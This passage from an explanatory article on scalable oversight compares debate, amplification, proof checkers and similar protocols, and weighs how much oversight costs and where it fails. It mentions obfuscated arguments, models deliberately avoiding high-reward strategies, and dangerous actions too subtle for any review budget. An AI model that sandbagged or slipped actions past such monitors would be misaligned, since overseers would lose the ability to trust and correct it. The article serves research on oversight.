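| Recursive debate | Those where a debater can find the flaw in a false argument | One path down the tree per debate | Safety against obfuscated arguments |
| Amplification | Those that split into questions the model can answer | Several calls to the model per question in each round | An opponent who looks for errors |
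| Doubly-efficient debate | Those whose whole argument a system can write out | Slightly more than the length of the full argument | Learned shortcuts |
| Planted test problems | Those where a debater can make up similar problems with known answers | A few extra questions per debate | Any guarantee for other problems |
| Imitative generalisation | Those where the lessons of the data fit into readable assumptions | One very large search | Knowledge that people can't read |
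| Prover-estimator debate | Those with a stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer | Within the proof's limit, which rises steeply with the number of subclaims per split | Correct answers with fragile arguments |
| Protocol by Li and colleagues | The same as prover-estimator debate | About ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to catch a lie | Correct answers with fragile arguments |
| Proof checker | Claims that people can state formally | Writing out the full proof | Everything that people can't formalise |
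| Training for approval | Any task that people can rate | One rating per answer | Assurance that the answer is right |

Developers could combine rows, using Lean for the mathematics in an argument, a track record for the forecasts, and debate for whatever connects them. The ceiling would then apply only to the steps of a long research plan that none of these methods can settle. But if the plan fails when any one of those steps is wrong, a few of them are enough to make the whole plan hard to trust.

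### The loss as a question of cost

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, argues that humans will more often lack the time to check an AI's work than the ability, and that it is a mistake to ask whether they can check it at all. Given enough time, people could understand almost any particular action, but an AI system takes far too many actions for them to study each one. Debate and similar methods are useful because they provide better supervision for the same amount of human time.

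Suppose a developer has 100,000 hours of expert time and a system that takes ten million actions in training. That allows 36 seconds per action, or ten hours per action if the developer trains on only 10,000 of them. Whether training on fewer actions is better depends on how much the model can learn from each example. Shlegeris thinks people often overlook the possibility that powerful models will need fewer labels, which would make it practical to spend much more effort on each one. One reader pointed to an experiment in which larger reinforcement learning models learned from less data, though the setting had several agents.

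The same reasoning applies to searching an argument for a hidden flaw. If checking one leaf costs a cent, an argument with a million leaves costs $10,000 to check in full, which is reasonable for an important decision. A billion leaves cost $10 million, and a trillion cost $10 billion. So the ceiling rises as computing gets cheaper, and it is higher for a decision about national infrastructure than for one of the ten million actions in a training run.

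Oversight takes time as well as money. Shlegeris notes that agents may have to wait while someone reviews a risky action, and that training during use works less well when the labels arrive late. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on such training to limit how many bad actions a system can take before the next correction. A thorough search that takes a week would weaken that protection even if the developer could afford the expense.

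Shlegeris accepts that some dangerous actions are too subtle to detect on any budget. He expects these to matter less for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world, because he thinks those systems won't be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape notice if the developer spent the project's whole budget examining the action.

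In a reply, a co-author of two of the debate papers agreed with this picture and described doubly-efficient debate as its purest form. In that protocol, more computing always allows more checking. The co-author also said that the aspects that aren't just a matter of quantity start to return in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. For example, no amount of computing would be enough to search the dishonest argument about RSA-2048.

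### Whether debate is still the best bet

In May 2020, Hubinger was fairly hopeful about debate's performance. He thought imitating human language would probably be enough to make amplification practical to train for tasks such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. He said the resulting system's capability would depend on whether people can always break hard tasks into easier ones, but only the people who supply the training data would need to do this, and they could be specially trained. He rated debate's potential higher because, with cross-examination, it could reach NEXP, while recursive reward modelling and an approval-based version of amplification could reach NP.

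Seven months later, Barnes and Christiano's report on obfuscated arguments lowered the limit for realistic debaters to the complexity class MA, which is close to NP. Debate therefore loses most of its theoretical lead over the other methods unless a new protocol restores it.

In 2025, Google DeepMind still planned to focus most of its human oversight work on debate. It described obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem, but argued that researchers can study debate's theory before superhuman systems exist and test parts of it on current language models. It preferred debate to weak-to-strong generalisation because its researchers were more hopeful about improving the training signal than about controlling how a model generalises from a poor one.

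Buhl and colleagues are also committed to debate but say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from it. Their sketch of such an argument requires a protocol without obfuscation, judges without large systematic biases, and evidence that the models aren't deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies. Their open questions for experiments include whether obfuscated arguments actually appear and whether instability is a real problem. They also ask whether the stability requirement could be relaxed, perhaps by turning unstable arguments into stable ones or by requiring debaters only to be honest, not always correct. Either change could recover some of the correct answers that prover-estimator debate now rejects.

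Irving, one of the co-authors, has since moved from the UK AI Security Institute to a new organisation, Resolution, as chief scientist. In August 2026 he debated scalable oversight, the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. A transcript by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, shows that they disagreed from the start. Yudkowsky said he expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, the performance lost by using debate hardly matters, because accepting that loss wouldn't make such systems safe. The size of the loss matters much more if Irving is right, since developers would then have to decide whether to accept it for a method that might work.
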